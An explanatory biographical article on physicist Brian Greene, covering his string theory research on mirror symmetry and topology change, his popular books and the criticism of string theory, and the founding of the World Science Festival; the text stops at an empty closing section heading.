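# Brian Greene: string theorist, popular author and co-founder of the World Science Festival

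## How did Greene become a physicist, and what did he contribute to string theory?

Brian Greene (born 1963) is an American theoretical physicist, a professor of physics and mathematics at Columbia University in New York, and the author of several bestselling books about physics. He and the television producer Tracy Day founded the World Science Festival in 2008. Greene studies string theory, the proposal that particles are tiny vibrating strings. The theory would unite quantum mechanics with gravity, but it requires extra dimensions of space. His reputation among physicists rests mostly on a handful of papers from 1990 to 1995 about the shapes those dimensions can take.

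### Education and posts

Greene, a native of New York City, left Stuyvesant High School in 1980 and earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Harvard in 1984. He then went to Magdalen College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship and worked under the particle theorist Graham Ross and the astrophysicist James Binney. His thesis, on superstrings and the astrophysical consequences of supersymmetric models, is dated 1986, and Oxford awarded him the doctorate in 1987.

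He returned to Harvard for a postdoctoral post with Shing-Tung Yau, one of the two mathematicians after whom Calabi–Yau spaces are named. Cornell hired him in 1990 and made him a full professor in 1995. He moved to Columbia in 1996, though his lecture notes from the following year still describe him as on leave from Cornell. He now directs Columbia's Center for Theoretical Physics, according to his university staff profile, *Brian Greene*.

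### Strings, extra dimensions and Calabi–Yau manifolds

String theory began in the early 1970s as an attempt to describe the strong nuclear force. *Spectral Networks* (2024) dates its revival to 1974, when theorists noticed that one vibration of a closed string had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity. Physicists still worried that quantum effects might destroy symmetries the theory needs, a defect called an anomaly. In 1984, the year Greene left for Oxford, Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that the anomalies cancel. A year later, four other physicists formulated the heterotic string, which brought the number of known consistent superstring theories to five. A student starting out then could work on a theory that included gravity and had just overcome a serious objection. Greene later wrote in *String Theory on Calabi-Yau Manifolds* (1997) that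 the euphoria of those years had led to "premature claims" about solving all the fundamental problems of particle physics.

String theory's extra dimensions come from a consistency condition. A moving string sweeps out a two-dimensional surface, and the quantum theory on that surface makes sense only if a number called the central charge, roughly a count of the independent ways the string can move, equals 15. Each dimension of spacetime contributes 3/2, counting the partner that supersymmetry (a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force particles) assigns to it. The three familiar dimensions of space and one of time therefore account for 6 of the 15, and something else has to supply the remaining 9. The most intuitive candidate is six more dimensions of space, making ten dimensions in total, with the extra six curled up so small that no instrument can detect them.

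Most six-dimensional shapes fail the same consistency test. To lowest order, a shape passes if it satisfies Einstein's equations for empty space (its Ricci curvature vanishes) and if complex numbers can serve as its coordinates in a suitably well-behaved way. Such shapes are called Calabi–Yau manifolds. There are a great many, and each gives different physics in the four large dimensions. Greene wrote that with no means of choosing the right one, "we lose predictive power". Critics later made the same complaint about string theory as a whole.

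### Mirror symmetry

The simplest curled-up shape is a circle. A string on a circle of radius R behaves exactly like a string on a circle of radius 1/R, in suitable units. A point particle can only travel around the circle, but a string can also wrap around it, and swapping the radii exchanges these two behaviors. Two different geometries can therefore produce the same physics. Mirror symmetry is the finding that this is also true of pairs of Calabi–Yau manifolds, which differ in topology and not just in size.

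A Calabi–Yau manifold can change in two ways without losing its defining properties. The surfaces inside it can change size, or its shape can change while its size stays fixed. The Hodge numbers *h*¹¹ and *h*²¹ count the independent changes of size and shape, respectively. The two kinds of change are very different geometrically, but in the quantum theory of the string they differ only in the sign of a certain charge, and which sign counts as positive is a convention.

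Lance Dixon found this mismatch odd and guessed that it could be resolved if each such quantum theory had two geometric descriptions, with size and shape exchanged. Wolfgang Lerche, Cumrun Vafa and Nicholas Warner developed the idea in 1989. It implied that Calabi–Yau manifolds should come in pairs with exchanged Hodge numbers. Some mathematicians thought this unlikely, because certain known manifolds had a very large *h*²¹ and nobody expected to find partners with an equally large *h*¹¹.

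Greene and Ronen Plesser supplied actual pairs in a paper of 1990. Greene and Plesser (1991), in *Mirror Manifolds*, give the argument in short form, with a manifold called the quintic as the simplest example. Take five complex numbers and treat two sets of five as the same point whenever one is a multiple of the other. This gives a space of four complex dimensions. Now keep only the points that satisfy

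*z*₁⁵ + *z*₂⁵ + *z*₃⁵ + *z*₄⁵ + *z*₅⁵ = 0.

Three complex dimensions remain, or six real ones. The quintic has *h*¹¹ = 1 because only its overall size can vary. It has *h*²¹ = 101 because the most general fifth-degree equation in five variables has 126 coefficients, and changes of coordinates absorb 25 of them. The Euler number, a standard measure of topology, is here 2(*h*¹¹ − *h*²¹) = −200.

Multiplying any coordinate by a fifth root of 1 leaves the equation unchanged, because the root raised to the fifth power is 1. Multiplying all five coordinates by the same root does not move any point. Of the other combinations, only those in which the powers of the root add up to a multiple of five preserve the Calabi–Yau conditions. That leaves a group of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 operations. Greene and Plesser then took the quotient, treating any points that these operations carry into one another as a single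 point. The resulting space is singular where an operation leaves a point fixed, but these singularities can be smoothed out. Only one of the 101 ways to change the shape remains after the quotient, while the smoothing adds 100 new sizes to the original one. The result has *h*¹¹ = 101, *h*²¹ = 1 and Euler number +200.

The exchanged numbers alone would not prove that strings behave identically on the two spaces, so Greene and Plesser relied on an exactly solvable description of the quintic. In 1989 Greene, Vafa and Warner had connected manifolds of this sort with products of minimal models, simple quantum theories whose properties physicists can calculate completely. The quintic corresponds to five copies of one such model, each with central charge 9/5, which add up to the required 9. Doron Gepner and Zongan Qiu had shown that dividing a minimal model by its own symmetry gives the same model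 with the sign of one charge reversed. Doing this to all five copies at once, with some care about which combinations are allowed, amounts to dividing the quintic by the group of 125. The quantum theory therefore stays the same apart from the sign convention, but the geometry changes, with size and shape exchanged.

Smaller groups work too. Greene and Plesser found that the quotients of the quintic fall into mirror pairs:

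| Operations in the group | (*h*¹¹, *h*²¹) | Euler number | Operations in the mirror's group | (*h*¹¹, *h*²¹) of the mirror | Euler number of the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the quintic itself) | (1, 101) | −200 | 125 | (101, 1) | +200 |
| 5 | (5, 49) | −88 | 25 | (49, 5) | +88 |
| 5 | (1, 21) | −40 | 25 | (21, 1) | +40 |
| 25 | (17, 21) | −8 | 5 | (21, 17) | +8 |

Several groups share the credit for mirror symmetry. At the same time as Greene and Plesser, Philip Candelas, Monika Lynker and Rolf Schimmrigk generated a large set of Calabi–Yau manifolds by computer and found that almost every one had a partner with the opposite Hodge numbers. This evidence was much broader than Greene and Plesser's, but it showed only that the numbers matched, whereas Greene and Plesser showed that the physics was identical for a restricted class of manifolds. David Morrison's guide for mathematicians,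 *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds* (1992), counts both results among at least four significant pieces of evidence. *Physics Research*, on Greene's website, uses the phrase "the discovery of mirror symmetry", but Columbia's term, "co-discovery", seems more accurate.

Mathematicians took notice because the work also offered a way to count sphere-like curves in a space, an old and very hard problem in geometry. The method uses the strength with which three particles interact in the resulting theory. On one manifold, this strength is a single integral, which Greene and Jacques Distler had proved in 1988 needs no corrections. When computed on the mirror, it is a topological number plus an infinite series, with terms for all the ways a string can wrap around the curves. Greene and Plesser pointed out that the two expressions must be equal, so anyone who can do the integral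 can work out how many curves there are.

Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes carried this out for the quintic in 1991. *Topology and physics*, a historical essay, lists their counts as 2,875 curves of degree one (straight lines), 609,250 of degree two and 317,206,375 of degree three, and the method works for any degree. Until then mathematicians had got as far as degree three, with great effort. *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) recounts that their far more complicated calculation agreed with the physicists' third number, and that Alexander Givental proved the general statement in 1996. Maxim Kontsevich had recast mirror symmetry as a purely mathematical conjecture in 1994. The curve counts would be correct whether or not string theory describes nature.

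### Topology change

In general relativity, space can stretch and bend, but its topology stays fixed, because a tear would create a point where the equations stop making sense. Physicists had long suspected that a quantum theory of gravity might permit tears. Greene and his collaborators could use mirror symmetry to check this.

Aspinwall, Greene and Morrison began with a mild kind of tear called a flop. In a flop, a two-dimensional sphere inside a Calabi–Yau manifold shrinks to a point, and a new sphere grows from that point in a different direction. The Hodge numbers stay the same, but surfaces inside the manifold intersect one another differently, so the new space is topologically distinct. When the sphere has zero size, the classical geometry is singular. In *Multiple Mirror Manifolds and Topology Change in String Theory* (1993), they studied the same process on the mirror manifold, where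 changes in the original manifold's size appear as changes in shape. They found that the whole flop is a smooth change of shape on the mirror, with no tear.

To test the picture, they chose an example in which the original singular space could be repaired in five topologically different ways. If flops are real in string theory, each of the five spaces must match a particular extreme shape of the single mirror. They calculated ratios of interaction strengths for the five spaces and for the five corresponding limits of the mirror, and the two sets agreed. One ratio was −7 for one of the spaces and 9 for another, and the corresponding limits of the mirror gave the same values.

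The string can avoid the singularity halfway because string theory adds a second variable to each size. Classically, the singular configurations form a wall between two regions, and the only way across is through it. In the enlarged space of possibilities, the truly singular cases are more like a pole in a field, so a path can go around them. Edward Witten reached the same conclusion at the same time by a different method, using two-dimensional gauge theories. Greene later stressed that the effect comes from the string being an extended object, not from violent quantum fluctuations of space, as people had expected.

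The second kind of tear, the conifold transition, is more drastic and changes the Hodge numbers. A three-dimensional sphere shrinks to a point, and the space around that point looks like the tip of a cone. Mathematicians knew they could repair the tip either by restoring the three-dimensional sphere or by replacing it with a two-dimensional one, which produces a different manifold. Candelas, Green and Tristan Hübsch had explored these transitions in the late 1980s, but the theory appeared to break down at the tip, and nobody had a physical mechanism for getting past it.

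In *Massless Black Holes and Conifolds in String Theory* (1995), Strominger identified the objects missing from the usual equations. Some string theories contain charged, membrane-like black holes that extend in three dimensions and can wrap around the three-dimensional sphere. To an observer in the large dimensions, a wrapped one looks like a small black hole, with a mass proportional to the volume it wraps. When the sphere shrinks to nothing, the black hole becomes massless. The usual equations leave out these black holes because they are heavy, which is a mistake once they become light. Including them removes the breakdown.

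This idea found its main application within two months. Greene, Morrison and Strominger (1995), in *Black Hole Condensation and the Unification of String Vacua*, returned to the quintic and adjusted its equation until 16 three-dimensional spheres collapsed together. The spheres are related, so if 15 collapse, the last one does too. As a result, 16 kinds of black hole become massless, but they carry charges under only 15 forces of the electromagnetic type. Because there is one more kind of black hole than there are forces, there is a direction in which the black hole fields can all take nonzero values without raising the energy, much as the Higgs field does in ordinary particle physics. When they do, the 15 force carriers acquire mass and one new massless field is left over. The Hodge numbers go from (1, 101) to (2, 86), since 101 − 15 = 86 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the Euler number goes from −200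 to −168. These numbers exactly match those of the manifold formed by replacing the collapsed spheres with two-dimensional ones.

If this is right, almost all the Calabi–Yau manifolds then known belong to one connected web, so the thousands of apparently separate versions of string theory are regions of a single theory. It would also mean that a black hole that loses its mass on one side of the transition reappears on the other as an ordinary vibration of a string, so there can be no fundamental distinction between the two.

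Greene and his colleagues pointed out that the argument assumes exactly one new massless state for each collapsing sphere, which Strominger could make plausible but could not derive. The close numerical fit that results is decent evidence for the assumption, and Greene cited later analyses that supported the counting. A larger limitation is that the result holds for type II strings, which in this setting have more supersymmetry than any realistic model could have. Greene and his colleagues wrote that even if every such version could be connected, "we are still quite far from making testable predictions".

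### Later work

After 2000 Greene turned towards cosmology. On his Columbia research page, *Brian Greene*, he describes an institute formed there to look for traces of string theory in cosmological data. *Inflation as a Probe of Short Distance Physics* (2001), which he wrote with Richard Easther, William Kinney and Gary Shiu, is based on the idea that a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe would have stretched microscopic ripples to astronomical size. If there is a shortest possible distance, it may have left a faint mark on those ripples, and hence on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. Greene's website describes the paper's calculations as the first of their kind, although the paper cites work on the same problem by Jérôme Martin and Robert Brandenberger from the year before. Nobody has found such a mark so far.

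His papers of 2022 and 2023 consider a different possibility, that our universe is a "brane", a three-dimensional sheet within a space that has one more dimension, rolled into a circle. *Superluminal Propagation on a Moving Braneworld* (2022), by Greene, Daniel Kabat, Janna Levin and A. S. Menon, examines what happens if the sheet moves around that circle. A signal that leaves the sheet and travels straight ahead through the extra dimension never exceeds the speed of light. The sheet comes around the circle and meets the signal again further along. Clocks on the moving sheet run slow, so people living there measure a shorter travel time and calculate that the signal went faster than light by a factor of 1/√(1 − β²), where β is the sheet's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 60 per cent of light speed the factor is 1.25, and it grows without limit as β approaches 1.

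Faster-than-light signals normally threaten cause and effect, because some observers would see them arrive before they were sent. In *Back to the Future* (2022), Greene and his co-authors explained that no paradox follows here because the order of cause and effect remains intact in the full space, however it appears from the sheet. Another physicist soon extended the effect to tilted sheets in *Superluminal anisotropic propagation and wavefront splitting on tilted and boosted braneworlds* (2022), but acknowledged that observing such effects "will be a challenge".

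Colleagues still honour Greene's early work. On 6 September 2026 he gave a public lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as part of a conference on fifty years of Calabi–Yau theory. Han Yangmei (2026), in *知名物理学家布莱恩·格林清华开讲* ("The well-known physicist Brian Greene lectures at Tsinghua"), reported that Yau introduced him, recalled their years at Harvard, and said he had learned more from Greene's research than he had taught Greene. Generosity is expected from an old friend introducing a speaker, but Yau had also been the source Greene and Plesser cited in 1991 for mathematicians' doubts that mirror pairs existed.

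## How did his books make string theory popular, and what did critics object to?

Greene is best known outside physics for *The Elegant Universe* (1999). The physicist Michio Kaku had already written popular books on string theory, but George Johnson, who reviewed Greene's book in *The New York Times*, thought it was deeper and clearer than Kaku's.

### *The Elegant Universe* and *The Fabric of the Cosmos*

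In *The Elegant Universe*, Greene turns to strings in the sixth of fifteen chapters, after explaining relativity and quantum mechanics. He says the two conflict because combining the equations of general relativity with those of quantum mechanics gives answers that make no sense, and he presents string theory as the solution. Later chapters cover extra dimensions, his own work on tears in space, and M-theory, a single theory that seems to underlie the five versions of string theory. One chapter discusses the lack of testable predictions, which was later critics' main objection.

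Greene's central analogy compares fundamental strings to violin strings. A violin string with fixed ends can vibrate only in certain patterns, each of which produces a different note. A fundamental string also has a limited set of patterns, but each one appears to us as a different particle. A more energetic vibration makes a heavier particle, because energy and mass are equivalent, and other features of the pattern determine properties such as electric charge. An electron and a quark are therefore the same kind of string vibrating in different ways, and the graviton corresponds to another pattern.

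Greene took the analogy further in *Why String Theory Still Offers Hope We Can Unify Physics*, a 2015 article for *Smithsonian* magazine. The twists of a French horn determine how the air inside it can vibrate. Strings are small enough to vibrate in the curled-up dimensions too, so the shape of those dimensions determines which particles exist. This is a good account of how string theory could explain the electron's mass, but it makes it easy to forget that nobody has calculated that mass from the theory. String theorists don't know which shape the curled-up dimensions have, and the number of candidates has grown from a handful in 1985 to a number too large to have a name.

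*The Elegant Universe* won the Aventis Prize, the Royal Society's award for science books, and was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, according to its publisher, W. W. Norton. John Schwarz, one of the founders of string theory, wrote that he knew of no errors in its account of the subject. The American Institute of Physics gave Greene its Gemant Award for interpreting physics research to the general public, and in the citation it commended the book for describing the "exhilaration and frustrations" of researchers.

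*The Elegant Universe* has sold more than a million copies, according to an older biographical note on Open Library. The mathematician and critic Peter Woit (2024) puts the figure at "something like 2 million" in his blog post *The Elegant Universe: 25th Anniversary Edition*. His estimate may be high, since a later biography gives more than two million for Greene's first three full-length books combined.

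*The Fabric of the Cosmos* (2004) is mainly about space and time, and discusses strings only towards the end. Greene begins with Isaac Newton's observation that water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides, so it must be rotating relative to something. Newton thought it was rotating relative to space itself, which would make space a real thing. Gottfried Leibniz and Ernst Mach thought that space is only a way of talking about how objects are arranged. Greene then turns to Einstein, for whom space and time together form something real. Later, Greene concludes that time does not flow and asks why it seems to have a direction. He marks disputed points in the text and puts the finer arguments in endnotes. The physicist Freeman Dyson recommended the book to non-experts for its picture of how physicists think, "whether or not the fashionable theories are here to stay".

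### Television and the stage

Greene presented a three-hour version of *The Elegant Universe* for NOVA, the science series on American public television, in the autumn of 2003. According to Physics Today's *NOVA Creates String Theory Miniseries* (2003), he made clear on screen that string theory had passed no experimental test and could be entirely wrong. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate and well-known skeptic, granted on the program that the theory seemed consistent and "very beautiful" but said he did not understand it. A four-part series based on *The Fabric of the Cosmos* followed in 2011.

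The first series won a Peabody, a major American broadcasting prize, as the University of Georgia's *63rd Annual Peabody Awards list of winners* confirms, and an Emmy in 2004. Short biographies often credit the second series with both awards too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Its opening episode, "What Is Space?", appears in Jackson Wild's *2012 Finalists & Winners* (2012), a film festival's list of honors, but that is neither a Peabody nor an Emmy.

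Greene's stage work *Icarus at the Edge of Time*, with music by Philip Glass, retells the Greek myth with a black hole in place of the sun. The choreographer Karole Armitage made a dance from *The Elegant Universe*, and her company performed part of it at the first World Science Festival.

### The case against string theory

Two books critical of string theory came out in 2006. Woit, who teaches in the mathematics department at Greene's university, called his *Not Even Wrong*, a phrase for ideas too vague to refute. According to Hachette Book Group's summary of the book, string theory "makes no predictions, even wrong ones", and has survived for that reason. Lee Smolin, a theorist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, wrote *The Trouble with Physics*. He was gentler about the theory itself. An endorsement on his website describes the book as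 a "loving account" of string theory, combined with a critique of how physicists came to give it so much weight.

Critics also objected to string theory's influence on jobs and publicity. In *Strung Out*, a review of both books, Lindley wrote that theorists who did not work on strings now had trouble finding posts in leading departments. Woit says that string theorists would not criticize the theory in public for fear of harming their group, and that other physicists kept quiet because they felt unqualified or feared retaliation. His position in a mathematics department protected him. He insists that he did not write his book as a direct reply to *The Elegant Universe*, but he counts Greene's book among the works that sold the public a "hyped story about unification".

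Greene answered the critics in *The Universe on a String*, published in *The New York Times* in October 2006. He accepted their central point, writing that they "justly emphasize" the lack of confirmed predictions. He attributed this to physicists still having only approximate versions of the theory's equations, and said precise predictions would have to wait for the exact ones. In the theory's favor, he wrote that every completed calculation had been free of contradictions and that many of the great discoveries of earlier physics appeared within the theory. He called it "silly" to abandon the most promising approach because it had missed an arbitrary deadline. He said he would stop working on string theory if it proved inconsistent, if an insuperable barrier kept it from making contact with data, or if a better theory emerged.

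However, the article partly supports the critics' point about falsifiability. Greene wrote that no single successful experiment would establish string theory, and that the failure of every experiment then planned would not refute it, because the effects might be too small to see. He may well be right, but Woit was objecting to this difficulty in refuting the theory.

The argument drew more than 900 people to a debate in New York in 2001, according to Symmetry's *Great String Debate*, which describes another debate in Washington in March 2007 between Greene and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. In 2011, Greene shared a stage with Smolin and said that he did not "believe in" string theory and had not ten years earlier, because he believes only ideas that make testable predictions, Scientific American's *String Query* reported. He did believe that it was one of the best approaches available. This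 is more cautious than his reputation suggests and might surprise enthusiastic readers of *The Elegant Universe*.

### *The Hidden Reality* and the multiverse

By then the dispute had widened. In 2003 Leonard Susskind, another founder of string theory, had been arguing that if the equations do not select one shape for the extra dimensions, perhaps all the shapes exist, each in its own universe. Greene took up this idea and eight others in *The Hidden Reality* (2011):

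| Multiverse | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| Quilted | Space is infinite, so conditions like ours must repeat somewhere far away |
| Inflationary | The rapid expansion of the early universe never ends everywhere, and it keeps producing new "bubble" universes |
| Brane | Our universe is a three-dimensional sheet, and other sheets may float near it in a larger space |
| Cyclic | Such sheets collide again and again, and each collision starts a new big bang |
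| Landscape | Each bubble universe has extra dimensions of a different shape, and so different particles and forces |
| Quantum | Every outcome that quantum mechanics allows really happens, each in its own branch |
| Holographic | Everything in our world mirrors processes on a distant surface |
| Simulated | Advanced civilizations run whole universes on computers |
| Ultimate | Every possible universe exists, whatever mathematics describes it |

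Greene told an interviewer that he was not arguing for the multiverse "in a monolithic way". In *Many universes, many theories* (Harris, 2011), he said the idea was worth taking seriously because researchers in cosmology, relativity, quantum mechanics and string theory kept running into it independently. Reviewers disagreed about his book on the subject. John Gribbin, quoted in The Week, called the multiverse "an idea whose time has come" but thought the book was Greene's weakest. In Scientific American's *Is speculation in multiverses as immoral as speculation in subprime mortgages?*, the science journalist John Horgan objected on moral grounds to talented physicists spending their time on the multiverse.

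The cosmologist George Ellis made the most careful case against it. In *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, a Scientific American article that names *The Hidden Reality* at the start, he pointed out that light has had time to reach us only from within about 42 billion light-years. Any other universes would lie beyond that horizon and could not affect us, so nobody can check a claim about them. Like nearly all cosmologists, he accepted that space probably continues beyond the horizon with more of the same. He rejected the further claim that regions with different physical laws exist and that this is established science.

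Much of the disagreement is about dark energy, which is speeding up the expansion of the universe. Its density is extremely small compared with what theorists would expect. If it were much larger, galaxies could not have formed. Supporters of the multiverse reason that if every density occurs in some universe, observers must find themselves in one where it is small. Ellis conceded that this was a possible explanation, and arguably the only scientific one available. But he noted that supporters who calculate how probable our value is must already assume many universes to average over. Such a calculation can show that the idea is consistent, but not that it is true.

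Greene and Ellis disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Greene told Harris that falsifiability was "the key question" and that some versions of the multiverse "stand outside science" because nobody could refute them even in principle. Ellis allowed that if experiments had confirmed string theory, its implications would be a legitimate argument for other universes. Neither thinks experiments have confirmed it. Ellis called the multiverse a productive research program, but wanted physicists to label it philosophical speculation. Greene wanted to keep at least some of it inside physics, arguing that mathematics has often led to ideas that physicists could test only later.

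### After the Large Hadron Collider

Greene had high hopes for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He said in 2003 that if it confirmed some of string theory's rough predictions, the theory might become as accepted as general relativity. Physicists there found the Higgs particle in 2012 but have not found any superpartners, the additional particles that supersymmetry requires.

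Greene was already less hopeful in 2015, when he wrote in *Smithsonian* that he had "only modest hope" that the theory would be tested against data in his lifetime. He compared string theorists to an athlete who promises eight gold medals and wins five, and admitted that they had set their goals as high as possible. Critics would dispute that comparison, since no experiment has supported the theory. If decades more passed without support, Greene expected other areas of science and mathematics to absorb it.

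In the anniversary edition of *The Elegant Universe* (2024), Greene acknowledged that string theory makes no specific, unambiguous predictions that current technology can test. He wrote that he would be "thrilled" to see it ruled out, because that would settle the question. But he denied that the failure to find superpartners had ruled it out. Strings are so small that probing them directly would take an accelerator about a million billion times more powerful than the present one, and the theory never fixed the masses of the superpartners. Calabi–Yau manifolds keep supersymmetry visible at low energies, but most of the shapes that solve the theory's equations do not. Greene admitted that he and others had been reluctant to study those other shapes because supersymmetry was so beautiful, and that he had thought it unlikely that the superpartners would be out of reach. His reasoning is sound,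 but it also means that the absence of a result many string theorists had expected need not count against the theory.

Greene's best reply is that every theory of quantum gravity is hard to test, because the relevant distances are far too small for any instrument to probe. This answers the charge that string theory is unusually untestable, but not the charge of overselling. He is less persuasive when he cites the number of gifted people who choose to work on the theory as a sign of its health, because those choices partly reflect where the jobs were, if Lindley was right about the job market.

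Greene's final grades for string theory were an A for unification and an "incomplete" for experiment. He also mocked detractors who ask, "with a straight face", why string theorists have not finished yet. Woit, with some justification, called this passage an "absurd and highly offensive straw-man argument". But he overstated his case in claiming that it was Greene's whole response to the critics, since Greene also discusses at some length whether an untestable theory counts as physics.

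Greene's other new argument rests on Juan Maldacena's 1997 discovery that a string theory with gravity can be exactly equivalent to a quantum field theory without it. Quantum field theory is the framework behind the best-tested predictions in science, so Greene wrote that its success casts an "experimental glow" on string theory. He qualified this in December 2025, in World Science Festival's *Approaching 50 Years of String Theory* (2025), a conversation with Edward Witten, the field's most influential theorist. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Greene noted that the field theories confirmed by experiments are not the one Maldacena used. He asked whether the link still gave Witten more confidence. "Well, sort of," Witten replied. Witten is persuaded because string theory keeps helping to explain other parts of physics and mathematics, and he finds it implausible that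 this is an accident.

Witten acknowledged that physicists still do not know the principles behind string theory, and that their models of real particles are not much more precise than the rough drafts of the 1980s. The multiverse explanation of dark energy upset him for years, and he made peace with it only because the universe "wasn't created for our convenience". Greene called the enormous number of possible shapes a real critique, but pointed out that there are infinitely many quantum field theories too, and physicists do not dismiss that framework as unscientific. He also asked whether string theorists had provoked some of the early hostility by talking about a "theory of everything", and Witten thought they might have, to some extent.

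### *Until the End of Time*: mind and free will

*Until the End of Time* (2020) is Greene's most recent full-length book; the next is due in autumn 2027. It covers the universe from the big bang to the far future, and its main theme is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Total entropy tends to rise, yet stars and living things are highly ordered. Greene explains that a system can become more orderly if it releases enough heat and disorder into its surroundings, as a steam engine does when it expels waste heat. He calls this exchange the "entropic two-step" and uses it to connect the formation of stars with the chemistry of life. Later chapters discuss consciousness, religion and art, and then a future in which thought becomes impossible. The publisher, Penguin, describes the book's moral as a duty to find our own meaning while we can.

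Greene is a physicalist, meaning he believes that everything, including the mind, consists of physical ingredients obeying physical law. He concludes that free will in the traditional sense, the ability to have done otherwise by choice alone, does not exist. In his view, a person is a collection of particles governed by the laws of physics, and a decision cannot change their course from outside those laws. Quantum mechanics makes some events a matter of chance, but a person does not control the chances either. Greene still uses the word "freedom" for the vast range of responses to the world that the organization of particles in a human being, unlike that in a rock, makes possible.

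Greene is confident that physical processes in the brain produce consciousness, with no extra ingredient, though he admits that the details are missing. The philosopher David Chalmers has called explaining why experience accompanies such processes at all the hard problem of consciousness. Greene takes the problem seriously but expects ordinary science to deal with it eventually. He bases this expectation on the record of physics so far, and a reader who thinks that experience is a different kind of thing from mass or charge has no strong reason to accept it.

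Witten shares most of this view. He compared consciousness to superconductivity, which is meaningless for a few atoms but well defined for a great many. Greene agreed that "we don't need anything else", and asked whether Witten could take credit for a breakthrough if the laws of physics had produced it through him. Witten said he just enjoyed it without worrying. They differed over quantum mechanics. Witten thinks nobody can discuss measurement satisfactorily without discussing the conscious observer, and Greene said this suggestion had him squirming in his seat. If Greene is right that physical processes are enough, nothing obvious limits consciousness to brains made of cells, and in 2026 he discussed the possibility of conscious machines.

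## How did the World Science Festival begin, and how does it work?

The World Science Festival is a program of public events and online videos about science, produced by the World Science Foundation, a New York nonprofit. It began in 2008 as a five-day festival in New York. Greene and Day have since added a sister festival in Australia and online courses, and most of the New York program now consists of single conversations spread over the year.

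### From Genoa to New York

Day, who is married to Greene, made her career as a news producer at ABC, where she worked on *Nightline* and *This Week with David Brinkley*. They met while she was producing the last segment of *The Century*, a program with the anchorman Peter Jennings. She went to a public discussion to look for two of the speakers, a Buddhist monk and a philosopher. Greene was speaking too, and she put him in the program. Jennings later suggested cutting "the boy scientist" to save time, but Day kept him in, and his was the last voice viewers heard.

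Greene described the festival's origin in *A Science Fête Project* (2008), an interview with Scientific American, which was also the festival's media partner. In 2005 he spoke at the Festival della Scienza, which fills the Italian city of Genoa with lectures, exhibitions and workshops for about two weeks every autumn. He and Day saw the excitement in the streets and decided to try something similar in New York on a grander scale. *Science For All* (DiTomasso, 2016) gives a slightly different but compatible account, in which Greene first learned of science festivals when the Italian translator of *The Elegant Universe* told him about the one in Genoa.

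Greene co-founded the festival mainly because the world depends more and more on science, yet much of the public finds it intimidating and leaves it behind after school. Citing a column by the journalist Nicholas Kristof, he added that educated people think it odd never to have heard of Shakespeare but acceptable not to know what a quark is, and that some are even proud not to know. He thought a celebration with enough famous scientists and press coverage might begin to change this.

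Day's idea was to produce the events like television. In Greene's experience, organizers tended to assume that science was rich enough to let them just put scientists on a stage to talk, which worked only some of the time. Day wanted producers to interview possible speakers at length, choose people who talked well together, and find a story with a dramatic arc. They would also help the scientists explain their ideas and add film and graphics where useful. The aim was an evening that could compete with Lincoln Center or Carnegie Hall.

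The founders first recruited a board of scientific advisers to show that scientists supported the plan, and then approached the city's university presidents one by one. Columbia, Rockefeller, the Cooper Union, New York University and the City University of New York joined as partners, along with three art museums, the Metropolitan, the Guggenheim and the Museum of Modern Art. Raising money took most of the time. Greene said he was glad they had never organized anything like it before, "because we would have known how foolish it was!"

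### The first festival

The first festival ran from 28 May to 1 June 2008, with 46 events at 22 venues. Columbia University advertised it as turning New York into "a grand stage where science is the headliner". It opened with an invitation-only summit for scientists, politicians and business people, where the organizers announced by live link with Oslo the winners of the first Kavli Prizes, which are international science awards.

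Many of the public events paired science with other subjects. The neurologist Oliver Sacks explored music and the brain with a Baptist church choir. The rock musician Mark Oliver Everett talked about his father, Hugh Everett, the physicist who first proposed the quantum version of the multiverse. The television host Charlie Rose moderated a panel called "What It Means to Be Human", which included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and several others. A street fair for families had owl pellets to dissect, miniature rockets and a robotic Disney dinosaur.

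Press reports put total attendance at about 120,000. The police estimated that 100,000 people came to the street fair, held on a Saturday in and around Washington Square Park. If both figures are right, about 20,000 attended everything else, which is still a large audience for panels on genomics and cosmology.

In "Pioneers in Science", one of the festival's smaller events, New York high school students interviewed the physicist Leon Lederman and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal in front of other students. Greene got the idea from a visit to a Midwestern school, where three students had prepared thoroughly and then questioned him about his research. A professional interviewer who doesn't understand an answer may politely move on after one follow-up question, but teenagers keep asking. This forces the scientist to find a fifth or sixth explanation, which Greene thought many people in the audience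 needed.

Greene had faced a similar choice with *The Elegant Universe*. Several publishers wanted only a broad outline because they doubted that readers would follow the details, and the first agent he approached returned the manuscript, saying nobody would ever publish it. He kept the details in. He wanted the festival to reach more people than the book had, without removing the science.

### How a program works

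World Science Festival's *Board of Directors* lists Greene as chairman and Day as chief executive. It also lists the actor Alan Alda, a member since the first year. Day runs the organization and its productions. Greene is the festival's best-known presenter and moderates many of the conversations.

On a typical evening in June 2024, Greene moderated a discussion of the Big Bang with Wendy Freedman, Katherine Freese and Will Kinney, according to the listing in Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *World Science Festival* (2024). Their subjects included the expansion of space, dark matter, dark energy and the possibility of other universes. Greene had worked in this area himself, and he and Kinney had written a paper together on the early universe in 2001. Such programs use a small panel of researchers and prepared visuals, and the festival puts recordings online, where most of the audience is. Greene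 later used the same format for conversations about artificial intelligence.

Broadcasters often moderated the big panels of 2008. A physicist who moderates can notice when a panelist avoids the question and restate a technical point without losing its meaning. Greene described this role to DiTomasso as that of a translator with one foot in research and the other among the general public. He also said that explaining an idea at several levels gives people "permission to not understand everything".

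But a moderator from the same field as his guests may share their assumptions. When Greene interviewed Edward Witten about string theory in 2025, both men had spent much of their careers on it. Greene raised several of the critics' objections, but they came up only because he chose to raise them, and a critic such as Peter Woit would probably have pressed them harder.

### Growth and the move online

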